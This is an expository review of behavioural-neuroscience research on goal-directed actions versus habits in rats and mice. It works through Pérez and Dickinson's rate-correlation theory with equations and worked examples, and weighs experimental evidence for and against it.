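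Resistance to punishment also differs from insensitivity to devaluation. The shock follows the response, so it could weaken a stimulus-response link directly, even if the rat doesn't foresee the shock. A goal-directed rat might also accept a shock because it wants the reward enough. Most of the male rats that kept working for food despite shocks had been goal-directed in the laboratory's earlier devaluation tests.

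### What the matching leaves open

The two comparisons from 1983 make it unlikely that either the chance of reward or the reward rate explains why ratio training favours goal-directed control. Pressing rate also seems a poor explanation. Wiltgen and colleagues' groups pressed at similar rates, and in Gremel and Costa's study, neither a mouse's pressing rate nor its reward rate at the end of training predicted its sensitivity to devaluation.

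Jones and colleagues list two remaining explanations. The flat feedback function of an interval schedule might prevent the animal from learning that reward depends on its presses. Interval schedules may also leave longer average gaps between presses and rewards, which might make it harder for the animal to connect the two. An ordinary switch from a ratio to an interval schedule can change both the feedback function and the gaps, so a difference in sensitivity to devaluation cannot by itself show which one matters.

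## The rate-correlation theory of goal-directed action

Dickinson thinks the feedback function explains the results of the 1983 comparisons. In his theory, an animal learns what its action produces by experiencing more rewards when it acts more often. A rat on a ratio schedule gets more rewards when it presses faster and fewer when it presses slower, whereas a rat on an interval schedule rarely experiences this correlation.

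The theory grew out of an explanation of response speed. In 1973 Baum divided experimental sessions into successive time periods and plotted the number of responses in each period against the number of rewards. He proposed that the correlation between these numbers determines how much an animal responds. In 1985 Dickinson used the same correlation to explain how an animal learns the link between a response and its outcome. He added a separate habit system, much like Thorndike's, to explain why responding continues after the outcome has lost its value.

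Pérez and Dickinson (2020), in *A theory of actions and habits*, turned this into a model that a computer can simulate. In the model, goal-directed control depends on the correlation, habits depend on rewards that closely follow a response, and the two add together. Pérez and Dickinson had set out the equations in their preprint a year earlier.

### Computing the correlation

The simulated rat divides time into samples of 20 seconds. It remembers how many presses it made and how many pellets it got in each of the last 20 samples, so its memory covers 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes. Every 20 seconds it adds a new sample, drops the oldest and computes an ordinary correlation coefficient:

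ρ = cov(b, r)/(s_b s_r)

Here b is the number of presses in a sample and r the number of pellets. The covariance, cov(b, r), is positive if samples with more presses than average tend to have more pellets than average. Dividing by the two standard deviations, s_b and s_r, keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Take a memory of only four samples, in which the rat pressed 5, 10, 15 and 20 times:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Correlation |
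|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | |
| Pellets, case A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Pellets, case B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 12.5 presses, so the samples differ from it by −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. In case A the average is one pellet, and the differences are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying each press difference by its pellet difference and adding the products gives 15. The squared differences add up to 125 for presses and 2 for pellets, so the correlation is 15 divided by √(125 × 2), or 0.95. In case B the products cancel out because the slowest and fastest samples each brought one pellet.

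If the pellets in case B were doubled, to 2, 0, 0 and 2, the correlation would still be 0, but the rat would earn four pellets for 50 presses, as in case A. The two cases would then have the same chance of reward per press and the same reward rate, yet according to this theory only case A would teach the rat that pressing produces pellets.

A single memory is short and noisy, so the model combines the latest correlation with earlier ones to get the goal-directed strength g:

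g = θρ + (1 − θ)ρ̄

Here ρ̄ is the average of the correlations so far, and θ is the weight on the latest one, set to 0.5 in the preprint's simulations. With that weight, if the latest correlation is 0.6 and the average is 0.2, g is 0.4. The formula for ρ̄ weights every past correlation equally, so a long history of ratio training would keep g elevated for some time after the schedule changed. The preprint, however, introduces the calculation as an exponentially weighted average, in which old experience gradually fades.

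If the memory contains no presses or no pellets, the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The model then leaves g at its last value, and this assumption strongly affects its predictions about extinction.

Perez and Dickinson tried sample lengths from 10 to 120 seconds and found that the length made little difference to the correlation at rates of 30 to 150 presses a minute. They chose 20 seconds mainly to limit the memory to a few minutes. But the samples must be long compared with the gaps between presses. If they lasted only one second, every sample with a pellet would also contain a press, on either schedule. A rat on a ratio schedule and a rat on an interval schedule would then experience the same correlation if they had the same pressing rate and the same chance of reward.

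### What the correlation explains by itself

Perez and Dickinson first simulated rats without habits, whose chance of pressing each second was g. These rats pressed faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules with the same chance of reward. They also pressed more slowly as the ratio requirement rose from 10 to 30 presses, and as the average interval lengthened from 30 to 90 seconds. Real rats had shown both patterns in experiments by Mazur in 1983 and Bradshaw and colleagues in 1981.

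It may seem odd that the ratio requirement affects the correlation at all, since doubling one's presses doubles the expected number of pellets on any ratio schedule. The reason is luck. Suppose a rat has the same chance p of pressing in every second, and each press has a chance n of earning a pellet. The long-run correlation is then

ρ = √(n(1 − p)/(1 − np))

For a rat that presses 12 times a minute (p = 0.2), the correlation between presses and pellets is 0.41 on RR5, 0.29 on RR10 and 0.20 on RR20. It is lower on the leaner schedules because more of the variation in pellets between samples is due to chance rather than the number of presses.

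The correlation can't explain all lever-pressing, so the model also needs habits. Rats on interval schedules press steadily for weeks, although the correlation they experience is low. And if g stays at its last value whenever pellets stop coming, a rat driven only by g would never stop pressing in extinction.

### Adding a habit

Each press changes the habit strength h, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. The model measures surprise against g + h, the combined prediction of both systems:

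- After a rewarded press, h increases by α₊(1 − (g + h)).
- After an unrewarded press, h decreases by α₋(g + h).

The learning rates α₊ and α₋ lie between 0 and 1, and α₊ is larger. On RR10 a rat makes nine unrewarded presses for each rewarded one, so with equal rates the habit would almost vanish.

Suppose that α₊ is 0.1, α₋ is 0.005, g is 0.3 and h is 0.4, so the rat expects a pellet with a strength of 0.7. A rewarded press is mildly surprising and raises h by 0.03, while an unrewarded press lowers it by 0.0035. These changes almost cancel out over one rewarded and nine unrewarded presses.

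The chance of pressing in each second is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−τ(Ig + h − C)))

This S-shaped curve turns total strength into a probability of pressing. C is the strength at which the rat is equally likely to press or not, and τ is the steepness of the curve. I is the current value of the food. It is 1 if the rat wants the food and 0 after complete devaluation, which therefore removes g from the sum and leaves h unchanged.

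With τ at 5 and C at 0.5, the rat has a 73% chance of pressing in any given second while it wants the food, and a 38% chance once the food is worthless. For a rat with the same habit but a g of only 0.02, the chance falls from 40% to 38% once the food is worthless. An experimenter would call the first rat goal-directed and the second habitual, even though their habits are identical.

### Ratio and interval training in the model

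Perez and Dickinson then simulated one of the 1983 comparisons. They trained simulated rats on an RI15 schedule and paired each with another on a ratio schedule with the same chance of reward per press. All began with the pressing rate expected after one session on RR5, and every session ended after 30 rewards.

By the third session, g was about 0.4 on the ratio schedule and close to zero on the interval schedule. Devaluation therefore had a much larger effect on the rats trained on the ratio schedule, as in the real experiment.

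This result supports the model less than it appears to, because Perez and Dickinson had already used the 1983 results to decide that g and h should be added together. The large difference in g is better evidence, since it comes from the schedules themselves once the rat computes a correlation. The simulated interval rats press on an interval schedule, and the equations for g don't refer to the type of schedule.

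Baum overstates the preprint's position when he objects that the theory treats food rate on an interval schedule as independent of responding. He thinks this assumption is why the theory can't account properly for interval performance. Perez and Dickinson use the same curved feedback function as Baum and say only that it becomes flat at high response rates. When they simulated rats without habits, g still varied with the length of the interval, presumably because those rats pressed slowly enough to reach the steeper part of the curve. Baum is right, however, that the theory does not predict the collapse of responding on very lean ratio schedules.

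### How practice produces a habit

In the simulations, g also falls on the ratio schedule as training goes on. Each press still has the same chance of reward, but the growing habit makes the rat press faster and more evenly. Once every sample contains about the same number of presses, the rat no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less.

By the formula for random pressing, a rat on RR10 with a 20% chance of pressing in each second experiences a correlation of 0.29. If that chance rises to 90%, the correlation falls to 0.10. The simulated rats could press at most once a second, which adds to the fall because a rat near that limit can't vary its rate much.

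Baum now states his law in terms of the slope of the feedback function. That slope is the same for an RR10 schedule on the hundredth day as on the first. Dickinson's theory can explain why practice produces habits only because it uses the correlation the animal has experienced.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats became insensitive to devaluation after long training on ratio schedules. Several laboratories have found similar effects of practice, but others have not. De Wit and colleagues, for example, reported in 2018 that they had twice failed to reproduce such an effect in people. Perez and Dickinson reply that habit formation depends on whether the correlation in memory becomes low, not on the schedule or the amount of training, and that responding can remain variable for a long time. Their reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless experimenters measure how much responding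 varied.

The theory predicts that responding should remain goal-directed on fixed-interval schedules. Animals on these schedules usually pause after a reward, then respond faster as the next one approaches, so fast responding and reward tend to fall close together however long training lasts. Random-interval schedules produce steady responding and a low correlation between response and reward rates. DeRusso and colleagues reported in 2010 that long random-interval training made responding insensitive to devaluation, while equally long fixed-interval training did not.

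If this explanation is right, the animals were learning from a correlation that is weak evidence of what they could control. On a fixed-interval schedule, the passage of time makes the animal respond faster and also makes the food available. Responding faster throughout the interval would bring hardly any more food. The theory does not distinguish this correlation from one that arises because responses produce rewards, so it can predict goal-directed control where the outcome rate barely depends on the action. It also uses variation in responding to explain why an animal that alternates between two actions for different foods remains goal-directed.

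### What survives extinction

When pellets stop, the last sample containing a pellet drops out of memory within about seven minutes. The correlation is then undefined, and g stops changing. The rat stops pressing because every unrewarded press lowers its habit strength, h, by α₋(g + h), until h is negative enough to cancel g. A rat that enters extinction with a g of 0.4 ends with an h of about −0.4. It still knows that pressing produces pellets, but the situation now inhibits the response.

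There is good evidence for the part of the prediction about knowledge. In a 1993 experiment that Perez and Dickinson describe, Robert Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for different foods, then stopped rewarding one of them. He used a third food to bring that response back, so that the rats made both responses at comparable rates, and then devalued one of the original foods. The rats made the response that had earned that food less often, and the reduction was about as large whether or not that response had gone through extinction.

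The rats evidently still knew which response had produced which food. A learner that kept only a running estimate of the chance of reward should have lowered that estimate towards zero, so devaluing the old food would have had little effect on its behaviour.

Devaluation takes several days, though, and extinguished responses often return with time, so extinction may have weakened the knowledge, which then recovered before the test. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, raised this problem with his own earlier results, tested it, and concluded that the associations remain functional. His earlier results covered both extinction and cases in which a different food replaced the original one. The model predicts that the knowledge also survives replacement if, as Perez and Dickinson assume, the rat computes a separate correlation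 for each type of food. The old food no longer appears in memory, so its g does not change.

If the response-outcome association survives extinction, something else must change to make the animal stop responding. In a companion paper, Rescorla (1993) examined whether extinction alters the association between the situation and the response. The rats pressed levers and pulled chains for pellets or sucrose while signals such as a light or noise were on. A negative h would be one such change in the situation-response association.

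In the simulation of extinction, the value of α₋ from the earlier simulations left the simulated rats still pressing at a low rate after 2,000 memory cycles of 20 seconds each, or more than 11 hours. Perez and Dickinson therefore used a higher value for extinction. The model explains why pressing declines, but they did not show that one set of learning rates gives realistic speeds for both learning and extinction.

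They also predict that g will fall if pellets continue to arrive but no longer depend on pressing, because the memory then contains both presses and pellets and the rat can compute a low correlation. When they wrote the preprint, they knew of no experiment that had trained animals this way and then devalued the outcome.

The same rule can explain why animals keep avoiding a shock that no longer comes. If pressing prevents shocks, samples with more presses contain fewer shocks, so g is negative. The value of a shock, I, is also negative, so the product of I and g is positive and makes the rat press. Once the rat presses enough to prevent every shock, its memory contains no shocks, g stays at its last value and the rat keeps pressing.

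Fernando and colleagues (2014) tested whether such avoidance is goal-directed. They trained rats to press a lever to avoid footshocks, then gave them shocks under morphine, away from the avoidance task, to make the shocks seem less unpleasant. In a later test without shocks, these rats pressed less than rats that had not had this treatment. Pressing therefore depended partly on how unpleasant the rats now found the shock.

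### The case against reward probability

Perez and Dickinson argue mainly against standard model-based learning and against associative theories, in which a response-outcome association grows stronger when reward follows the response more reliably. Both accounts make goal-directed control depend on the probability of reward, so neither can explain the results of the 1983 comparisons.

Changing how a learner chooses its response speed doesn't solve the problem. Niv and colleagues proposed a reinforcement-learning model in which an animal weighs the extra reward from responding faster against the extra effort. The model correctly predicts faster responding on ratio schedules, because responding faster earns more reward on those schedules. But it is model-free, so it predicts that devaluation will have no effect in an extinction test on either schedule.

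Miller and colleagues published a model in 2019 that does predict different sensitivity to devaluation between schedules. Perez and Dickinson dismiss it, arguing that it needs arbitrary assumptions to do so. Their own model also makes arbitrary assumptions, including the size of the memory and the different learning rates for reward and non-reward, but it derives the schedule effect from a quantity the animal could plausibly compute.

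Pérez found that people responded at similar rates on two interval schedules with different chances of reward, which gives the theory some further support. However, the full model also includes a habit component that strengthens with the chance of reward, so it predicts equal rates only if habits contributed little in that experiment.

This is a strong argument against the claim that reward probability alone determines goal-directed control. It doesn't show that animals compute a correlation over samples of time, because the delays between presses and pellets could still be the explanation.

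### Lasting differences in speed

The model predicts that rats on ratio schedules press faster than rats on interval schedules early in training, but that the difference then disappears. In experiments, animals keep pressing faster on ratio schedules for as long as training continues.

The model's prediction follows from using g + h in the prediction error. If the chance of reward per press is the same on both schedules, h changes until g + h reaches the same level on both. With the learning rates in the example above and a chance of 1 in 10, that level is about 0.69. The ratio rat might reach it with a g of 0.3 and an h of 0.39, and the interval rat with a g of 0.02 and an h of 0.67. They would press equally fast, but devaluation would leave the ratio rat pressing much more slowly than the interval rat. The similar levels that Dickinson and his colleagues found in 1983 would be only temporary.

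Perez and Dickinson think real animals keep pressing more slowly on interval schedules than on ratio schedules because interval schedules reward pauses. Their habit rule can't represent this effect because it ignores the time since the last press. A regulated-probability interval schedule, which has a flat feedback function but doesn't reward pauses, should therefore produce the same rate of pressing as a ratio schedule in the long run.

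The experiments with rats gave conflicting results, but people in a study by Perez and Soto responded faster on the ratio schedule. The preprint calls such a lasting difference "an anomaly for our dual-system model".

### No control by signals

The other gap that Perez and Dickinson acknowledge is that g depends only on presses and pellets, not on the situation in which they occur. Colwill and Rescorla showed in 1991 that rats can learn which food a response earns in each situation. During one signal, one response earned food A and another earned food B. During a second signal, the foods were swapped. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats made each response more during the signal in which it had earned the food they still wanted.

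Each response had produced both foods and each signal had accompanied both, so the rats could solve the problem only by learning which response earned which food under which signal. The model has one g for each pairing of response and food, so g would be the same under both signals.

Thrailkill and Bouton (2015) suggests that a model can sometimes correctly ignore the situation. Rats were trained briefly in one chamber and tested in another familiar one, and the change did not alter the size of the devaluation effect. After longer training, when the rats no longer responded to devaluation, the same change made them press less. In the model's terms, goal-directed strength (g) transfers between chambers, while habit strength (h) depends on the chamber in which it developed.

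But this makes it difficult to explain Gremel and Costa's mice, which Perez and Dickinson cite as a replication of the schedule effect. Those mice were goal-directed only in the ratio setting, although the lever and the food were the same in both. A single g for pressing and that food would stay fixed throughout the unrewarded tests, so it would contribute the same strength in both settings. To predict this result, the model would have to store a separate g for each setting, and it would then have to explain in another way why some rats' goal-directed pressing carried over to a new chamber.

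## Evidence against the rate-correlation theory

Training every animal on an interval schedule and varying only the correlation tests the rate-correlation theory more directly than comparing ratio and interval schedules. Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) did this with rats in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. They arranged random-interval schedules so that some rats experienced a strong correlation between pressing and food and others a weak one, and then devalued the food. If Dickinson is right, the rats with the strong correlation should have been more goal-directed.

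In the first experiment, the rats were goal-directed whether the correlation had been strong or weak. In the second, which used leaner schedules, the rats' pressing seemed habitual, again regardless of the correlation. Whether the rats were goal-directed depended instead on how often food became available. A third experiment, which contrasted RI15 with RI45, confirmed this.

In the third experiment, rats also became goal-directed after extensive training on these schedules. In the fourth, goal-directed control was stronger and appeared sooner on fixed intervals than on random ones, but it again emerged on the random schedule after long training.

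The first two experiments are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. If every rat in the first experiment was already clearly goal-directed, a stronger correlation could hardly have made them more so. If the schedules in the second were so lean that no rat learned much about the lever, the correlation could have had little effect. A schedule of intermediate richness, on which some rats respond to devaluation and others don't, would test the theory better.

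The theory can also explain why richer schedules favour goal-directed control. The feedback function for interval schedules implies that a rat pressing 30 times a minute at random moments would gain 1/72 of a pellet a minute from one extra press a minute on RI15, but only 1/552 on RI45. The correlation between pressing and food should therefore be higher on the richer schedule. But the theory can't explain why the correlation made no difference between rats on equally rich schedules.

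The effect of extensive training is harder for the theory to explain. In Pérez and Dickinson's simulations, practice lowers the goal-directed strength, g, but Garr and colleagues found the opposite change. Pérez and Dickinson can give their usual reply that the correlation in the rat's memory is what matters. For this to explain the result, the rats' pressing must have become more variable with practice. That is possible, but a defender of the theory would need to show it in the records of when the rats pressed.

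### Fixed and random intervals

This reply works best for fixed-interval schedules. The main evidence comes from DeRusso, Fan and colleagues (2010), in *Instrumental uncertainty as a determinant of behavior under interval schedules of reinforcement*, who trained mice on three schedules with the same average interval of 60 seconds:

- On the fixed schedule, a pellet became available every 60 seconds.
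- On the intermediate schedule, there was a 50% chance of a pellet becoming available every 30 seconds.
- On the most random schedule, there was a 10% chance every six seconds.

After two days on these schedules, mice in all three groups pressed less when they had just filled up on the pellets. After four more days, only the fixed-interval mice still did. The experimenters then reversed the rule, so that a pellet came every 20 seconds if the mouse left the lever alone, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The fixed-interval mice cut their pressing more than the mice from the most random schedule did.

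The feedback function is nearly the same on all three schedules, so it can't by itself explain these results. Pérez and Dickinson instead appeal to scalloping, in which animals on a fixed-interval schedule pause after each pellet and then speed up.

DeRusso and colleagues detected no difference between the schedules in the correlation between presses and pellets, but their measurement doesn't refute the theory. The model uses samples of 20 seconds, whereas they divided time into bins of 0.2 seconds. In such short bins, the correlation mostly reflects the fact that a press delivers each pellet, which is true on every interval schedule.

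It is less clear that scalloping always produces the high correlation that the reply needs. Suppose a mouse on a fixed 60-second interval doesn't press for 30 seconds after a pellet, then makes 2, 4 and 6 presses in the next three ten-second stretches. The correlation depends on where the 20-second samples begin and end:

| A sample ends | Presses in successive samples | Pellets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
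| Just after the pellet | 0, 2, 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.98 |
| Ten seconds after the pellet | 0, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| Just before the pellet | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.60 |

In the last case, the pellet counts towards a sample in which the mouse is mostly pausing. Over all possible positions, samples with a pellet still contain more presses than average, so the theory can explain the result for this mouse. If pressing rose evenly from zero after one pellet to a peak at the next, the positive and negative cases would cancel. The reply is therefore plausible for mice that take long pauses after eating, but it needs a simulation using real animals' presses.

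DeRusso and colleagues prefer an explanation based on contiguity, the closeness in time between an action and its outcome. They found that the time from each press to the next pellet was much shorter on the fixed schedule. Some of this difference comes from the schedules themselves. A mouse that pressed steadily would wait an average of about 30 seconds from a press to the next pellet on the fixed schedule, 45 on the intermediate one and 57 on the most random one. These averages differ because random schedules mix short and long intervals, and a steady mouse makes most of its presses in the long ones. Pausing after each pellet shortens the average further on the fixed schedule, because the mouse skips the presses that would have been furthest from the next pellet.

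Contiguity fits this experiment well, but DeRusso and colleagues manipulated how predictable the intervals were, not contiguity itself, and they acknowledge that contiguity may not be a sufficient explanation. Contiguity also does not easily explain the original difference between ratio and interval schedules. If a rat presses 30 times a minute at random moments, the average time from a press to the next pellet, counting zero for presses that earn one, is 60 seconds on both RI60 and the ratio schedule with a 1-in-31 chance of reward. Average contiguity is therefore the same on both schedules, but pressing faster earns many more pellets on the ratio schedule than on RI60.

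Rats press in bouts. An interval schedule tends to reward the first press after a gap, so the rest of the bout comes long before the next pellet. A ratio schedule is just as likely to reward a press in the middle of a bout. The contiguity of presses and rewards could therefore still contribute to the difference between the schedules, but only to the extent that animals press unevenly.

### Does goal-directed control grow with practice?

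Garr and colleagues propose that goal-directed control grows each time an outcome follows an action, and faster when the two are close together in time. This would explain most of their 2019 results. Rich schedules provide more action-outcome pairings per session, fixed intervals bring presses closer to the food, and long training adds pairings even on a lean schedule.

In 2021 Garr and other colleagues tested the proposal on ratio schedules. Rats trained on fixed and random ratios differed early on in how closely food followed their presses, so they should also have differed in how fast they became goal-directed. But both groups were equally sensitive to devaluation, and their goal-directed control lasted through overtraining. The experiment supports the idea that practice can strengthen or at least preserve goal-directed control, but not the idea that contiguity determines how fast it grows.

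The rate-correlation theory can explain this experiment too, provided that the rats' pressing stayed variable. The fixed ratio also helps the theory, because the number of presses almost completely determines the number of pellets, which keeps the correlation high. The experiment does little to favor either explanation.

A larger difficulty for Garr's proposal is that long training has often produced habits. In Adams's 1982 experiments, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 did not. Researchers came to treat overtraining as a standard way to produce habits.

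"Overtraining" has no fixed meaning, though. It usually refers to training that continues well after the animal has learned the response, but laboratories measure it in days, rewards or presses. More training also changes several things at once: the animal experiences more pairings of press and food, its pressing may become steadier, the food becomes more predictable, and the chamber becomes more familiar. Two experiments that both overtrain their animals can differ in all of these.

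Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) report in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* that overtraining did produce habits. They held 27 mice still by a metal ring attached to the skull, a method that lets researchers follow individual neurons under a microscope. Each mouse could press a lever for chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured nutrition drink. All the mice were first rewarded for every press, then spent one day on a variable-interval schedule averaging 15 seconds. One group then trained for two days on a 30-second schedule and the other for seven, in daily one-hour sessions.

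Before an unrewarded test, the mice had free access for 45 minutes to either the flavour they had earned or the other flavour. Mice with two days of training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour (p < 0.0001), while mice with seven days showed no detectable effect (p = 0.63). The interaction between training and devaluation, which tests this difference directly, was also significant (p < 0.0001). When Manusky and colleagues then rewarded the mice for not pressing, the overtrained mice pressed more and so obtained fewer rewards. They also pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day.

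This fits the theory's general prediction that practice produces habits, but the mechanism is uncertain. The rules for rationing water to these mice covered sessions of up to 100 presses, which suggests that many mice pressed less than twice a minute. At 100 presses an hour on a 30-second schedule, one extra press a minute would earn about 0.23 more rewards a minute, so the feedback function would be far from flat. If the mice pressed this slowly, it is hard to see why the correlation they experienced would have disappeared within a week.

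Manusky and colleagues also used a drug-controlled receptor to inhibit the dorsolateral striatum, which earlier lesion studies had linked to habits. Overtrained mice then became sensitive to devaluation again. In the rate-correlation model, removing a habit leaves only the remaining goal-directed strength. If overtraining had reduced that strength almost to zero, the mice should have stopped pressing. Instead, they pressed according to what the drink was worth, so they apparently still knew what the lever produced.

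Other animals have stayed goal-directed through long interval training. Jonkman and colleagues (2010) and Corbit and colleagues (2014) reported this in rats, and Hu and colleagues found it in rats that alternated between schedules. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, a study of rats on random-interval schedules, devaluation had no detectable effect after two or eight sessions but reduced pressing after 16. The effect was greater after moderate training than after limited or extended training.

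Some of these findings would be compatible if goal-directed control first rose and then fell with practice. Rats tested early and again at the peak would appear to become goal-directed with practice, while rats tested first at the peak and again later would appear to become habitual. Garr's proposal accounts for the rise, and Pérez and Dickinson's theory accounts for the fall.

### Attention to the action

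Thrailkill, Bouton and their colleagues think the key factor is how predictable the reward is. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals pay less attention to a signal once they have learned exactly what follows it. In *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018) suggest that an animal likewise stops attending to its own behaviour when reward becomes predictable, and that the situation then comes to trigger the response without any thought of the outcome.

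In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever during a 30-second tone. Food was available on an RI30 schedule only while the tone was on. Even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,000 rewarded presses, the rats pressed less once the experimenters had made the food disgusting. Rats that can press at any time have formed habits after about 360 rewarded presses.

With this procedure, about half of the tones ended without food. The experimenters therefore compared these rats with others that could earn at least one pellet in every tone, while keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same. The rats that got food in every tone formed a habit, while those that got it in about half of the tones stayed goal-directed. In 2021 Thrailkill and colleagues found the same difference with tones lasting only six seconds.

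The rate-correlation theory predicts the reverse. Suppose that a third of the rat's 20-second samples contain a tone, and that it presses equally often in each of these samples and not at all in the others. If every tone brings one pellet, the correlation between presses and pellets is 1. If only half of the tones bring a pellet, the correlation falls to 0.63, because the rat also presses in samples without food. The rats with the lower correlation should have been less goal-directed, but they were the ones that responded to devaluation. Appealing to the correlation in memory doesn't help, because it is this correlation that differs in the wrong direction.

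Habits can also form quickly on a ratio schedule. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017), each trial began when a lever slid into the chamber. After five presses, the lever slid out and the rat received its reward. Rats working for sugar solution were insensitive to devaluation in tests after 5, 17 and 43 sessions. When the lever stayed in the chamber throughout and every fifth press earned sugar, rats remained goal-directed.

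If a rat finishes its five presses within one of the model's samples, that sample contains five presses and a reward, and samples between trials contain neither, so the correlation is close to 1. The theory therefore predicts strong goal-directed control in the condition that produced habits. The contiguity hypothesis also fails to predict these habits, because all five presses come shortly before the reward. A defender of the theory could assume that the rat computes the correlation only while the lever is present, but would still have to explain why that correlation is lower than for rats that always have the lever.

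The experiment was small, with only five rats per reward in the longest comparison, and its results depended on the reward and the test. Rats working for grain pellets stayed sensitive to devaluation by satiety throughout. But they kept pressing when Vandaele and colleagues paired the pellets with illness instead, and also after a period in which free pellets had weakened the link between pressing and food.

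Lever insertion also poses some difficulty for the attention account. Thrailkill and colleagues repeated their comparison using lever insertion as the signal, and rats formed habits whether food came on every trial or only half of them. They suggest that the lever's insertion is so noticeable that some unrewarded trials do little to weaken it as a signal. That may be true, but it makes the account less precise about when uncertainty should prevent a habit.

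The attention account also seems to conflict with DeRusso and colleagues' results, because their mice stayed goal-directed when they could predict when food would come, whereas predictable food led to habits in the tone experiments. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* (Lin, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2020) proposes that both results depend on attention. On a fixed-interval schedule, the animal has to keep track of time, and the sustained attention this requires keeps its behaviour goal-directed. On a random-interval schedule, timing the interval is pointless, so the animal can press steadily without paying much attention.

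To test this, they trained 36 rats for 14 days on a fixed 60-second interval, with ten seconds to collect each pellet. For the next 14 days, one group heard a tone as soon as a pellet became available, so these rats no longer had to track the time. A second group heard tones timed by the first group's sessions, and these tones didn't reliably indicate when food was ready. A third group heard no tones.

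Rats that heard no tone or the uninformative tone stayed sensitive to devaluation. Rats that heard the informative tone were sensitive before the tone training but not detectably so afterwards (p = 0.11). This evidence is weaker than it appears because the change within that group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), two of its 12 rats dropped out of the analysis, and Lin and colleagues analysed each group separately instead of testing whether the groups differed.

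The result, if it holds up, is hard to explain with the correlation theory. The groups made similar numbers of presses and earned similar numbers of pellets. A rat that waits for a tone presumably makes more of its presses near the pellet, which would tend to raise both contiguity and the correlation. Under either a contiguity or a correlation account, the informative tone should therefore have kept the rats goal-directed.

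Attention can also return, and if the account is right, goal-directed control should return with it. In 2020 Bouton and colleagues gave rats enough random-interval training to form a habit, then devalued the food by pairing it with illness. Some of the rats unexpectedly received a different kind of pellet in their home cages for 30 minutes just before the test. They pressed less for the devalued food, while rats that did not receive the unexpected pellets kept pressing out of habit. A single session in which the lever produced a different pellet had a similar effect.

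A change of place can also restore goal-directed control. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats briefly in one chamber and then for much longer in a second, where their pressing became habitual. When the rats returned to the first chamber, they were sensitive to devaluation again. In another experiment, rats that had formed a habit in the second chamber were goal-directed in a third chamber where they had never been trained to press.

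Pérez and Dickinson's reply can't explain the effect of the surprise pellets. In their model, goal-directed strength changes only when the rat's memory of presses and pellets changes, and eating something else in the home cage adds nothing to that memory. The rats must already have known what the lever produced, although habit had kept that knowledge from affecting their pressing. Pérez and Dickinson could change the model so that habits suppress goal-directed control without erasing it, but then they could no longer use a falling correlation to explain why practised rats ignore devaluation.

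## Why a choice between two actions protects against habits

Teaching rats two actions that earn different foods is one of the most dependable ways to keep them goal-directed, and the rate-correlation theory does better at explaining this. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes a 1985 study by Colwill and Rescorla as a classic case of actions that did not become habitual despite long training. The rats in that study pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. In 1988, Colwill and Rescorla reported that the links between actions and outcomes played a growing role as training went on.

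Unlike an ordinary lever-pressing rat, a rat trained this way has a second action available and eats a second food. Kosaki and Dickinson separated these two factors in 2010.

### Two levers or one

Hungry rats trained for 20 sessions on random-interval schedules averaging 60 seconds. The choice group had two levers at the same time, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution. The other group had a single lever that earned one of these foods, while the other food arrived at the same average rate whatever the rat did. Both groups therefore ate both foods.

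Kosaki and Dickinson then made the rats averse to one of the foods and tested them without rewards. According to Perez and Dickinson, the rats with two levers pressed much less on the lever that had earned the devalued food. The rats with one lever pressed equally often whether they had an aversion to the earned food or to the free one.

The choice rats showed the same effect when only one lever was available in the test, so the protection came from having had a choice during training, not from switching to a better option during the test.

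The rate-correlation theory attributes this to the rat's switching between levers. While the rat works on the left lever, it doesn't press the right one or get that lever's food. When it switches, the right-lever presses and food start again. However practised the rat is, its memory therefore contains some stretches with many right-lever presses and some of that lever's food, and others with little of either. A rat with only one lever eventually presses so steadily that this variation disappears.

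Perez and Dickinson found in the original data that the rats had switched levers about every ten seconds. They gave their simulated rats a 10% chance of switching in each second. In the simulation, goal-directed strength stayed substantial even after habit strength had stopped growing.

With a 10% chance of switching each second, a rat stays away from a given lever for a full 20-second sample only about 7% of the time. But the time it spends at that lever varies enough, typically between about 4 and 16 seconds per sample, to keep the correlation positive.

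A simpler possibility is that two competing actions keep each other's habits weak. In the simulation of the same experiment in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, both habits reached only about half of full strength after extensive training, too little to outweigh the food's loss of value. On this account, choice needn't improve what the rat knows about its levers. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats did press each lever less when they had two, which fits this account but also fits the correlation theory, because slower pressing puts a rat on a steeper part of the interval feedback function.

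### Two actions for the same food

The correlation theory's more distinctive prediction is that a second lever should give no protection against habits when both levers earn the same food. A rat gets as much food while working on one lever as on the other, so pressing either lever no longer goes with getting more food, and the correlation for each should be close to zero.

Peter Holland had already run this comparison in 2004. He trained two groups of rats to make two responses on interval schedules. In one group each response earned a different food, and in the other both responses earned the same food. After extended training, only the rats that earned two foods were sensitive to devaluation.

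This is a success for the theory, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition weakens habits, since two responses should compete whatever they earn. But Holland suggested another explanation, that a rat that only ever earns one food has no reason to keep track of its particular taste and may come to represent it just as something good. An aversion to the taste would then not affect its responding. A rat that earns two foods has to tell them apart, so an aversion to one can still affect how it responds.

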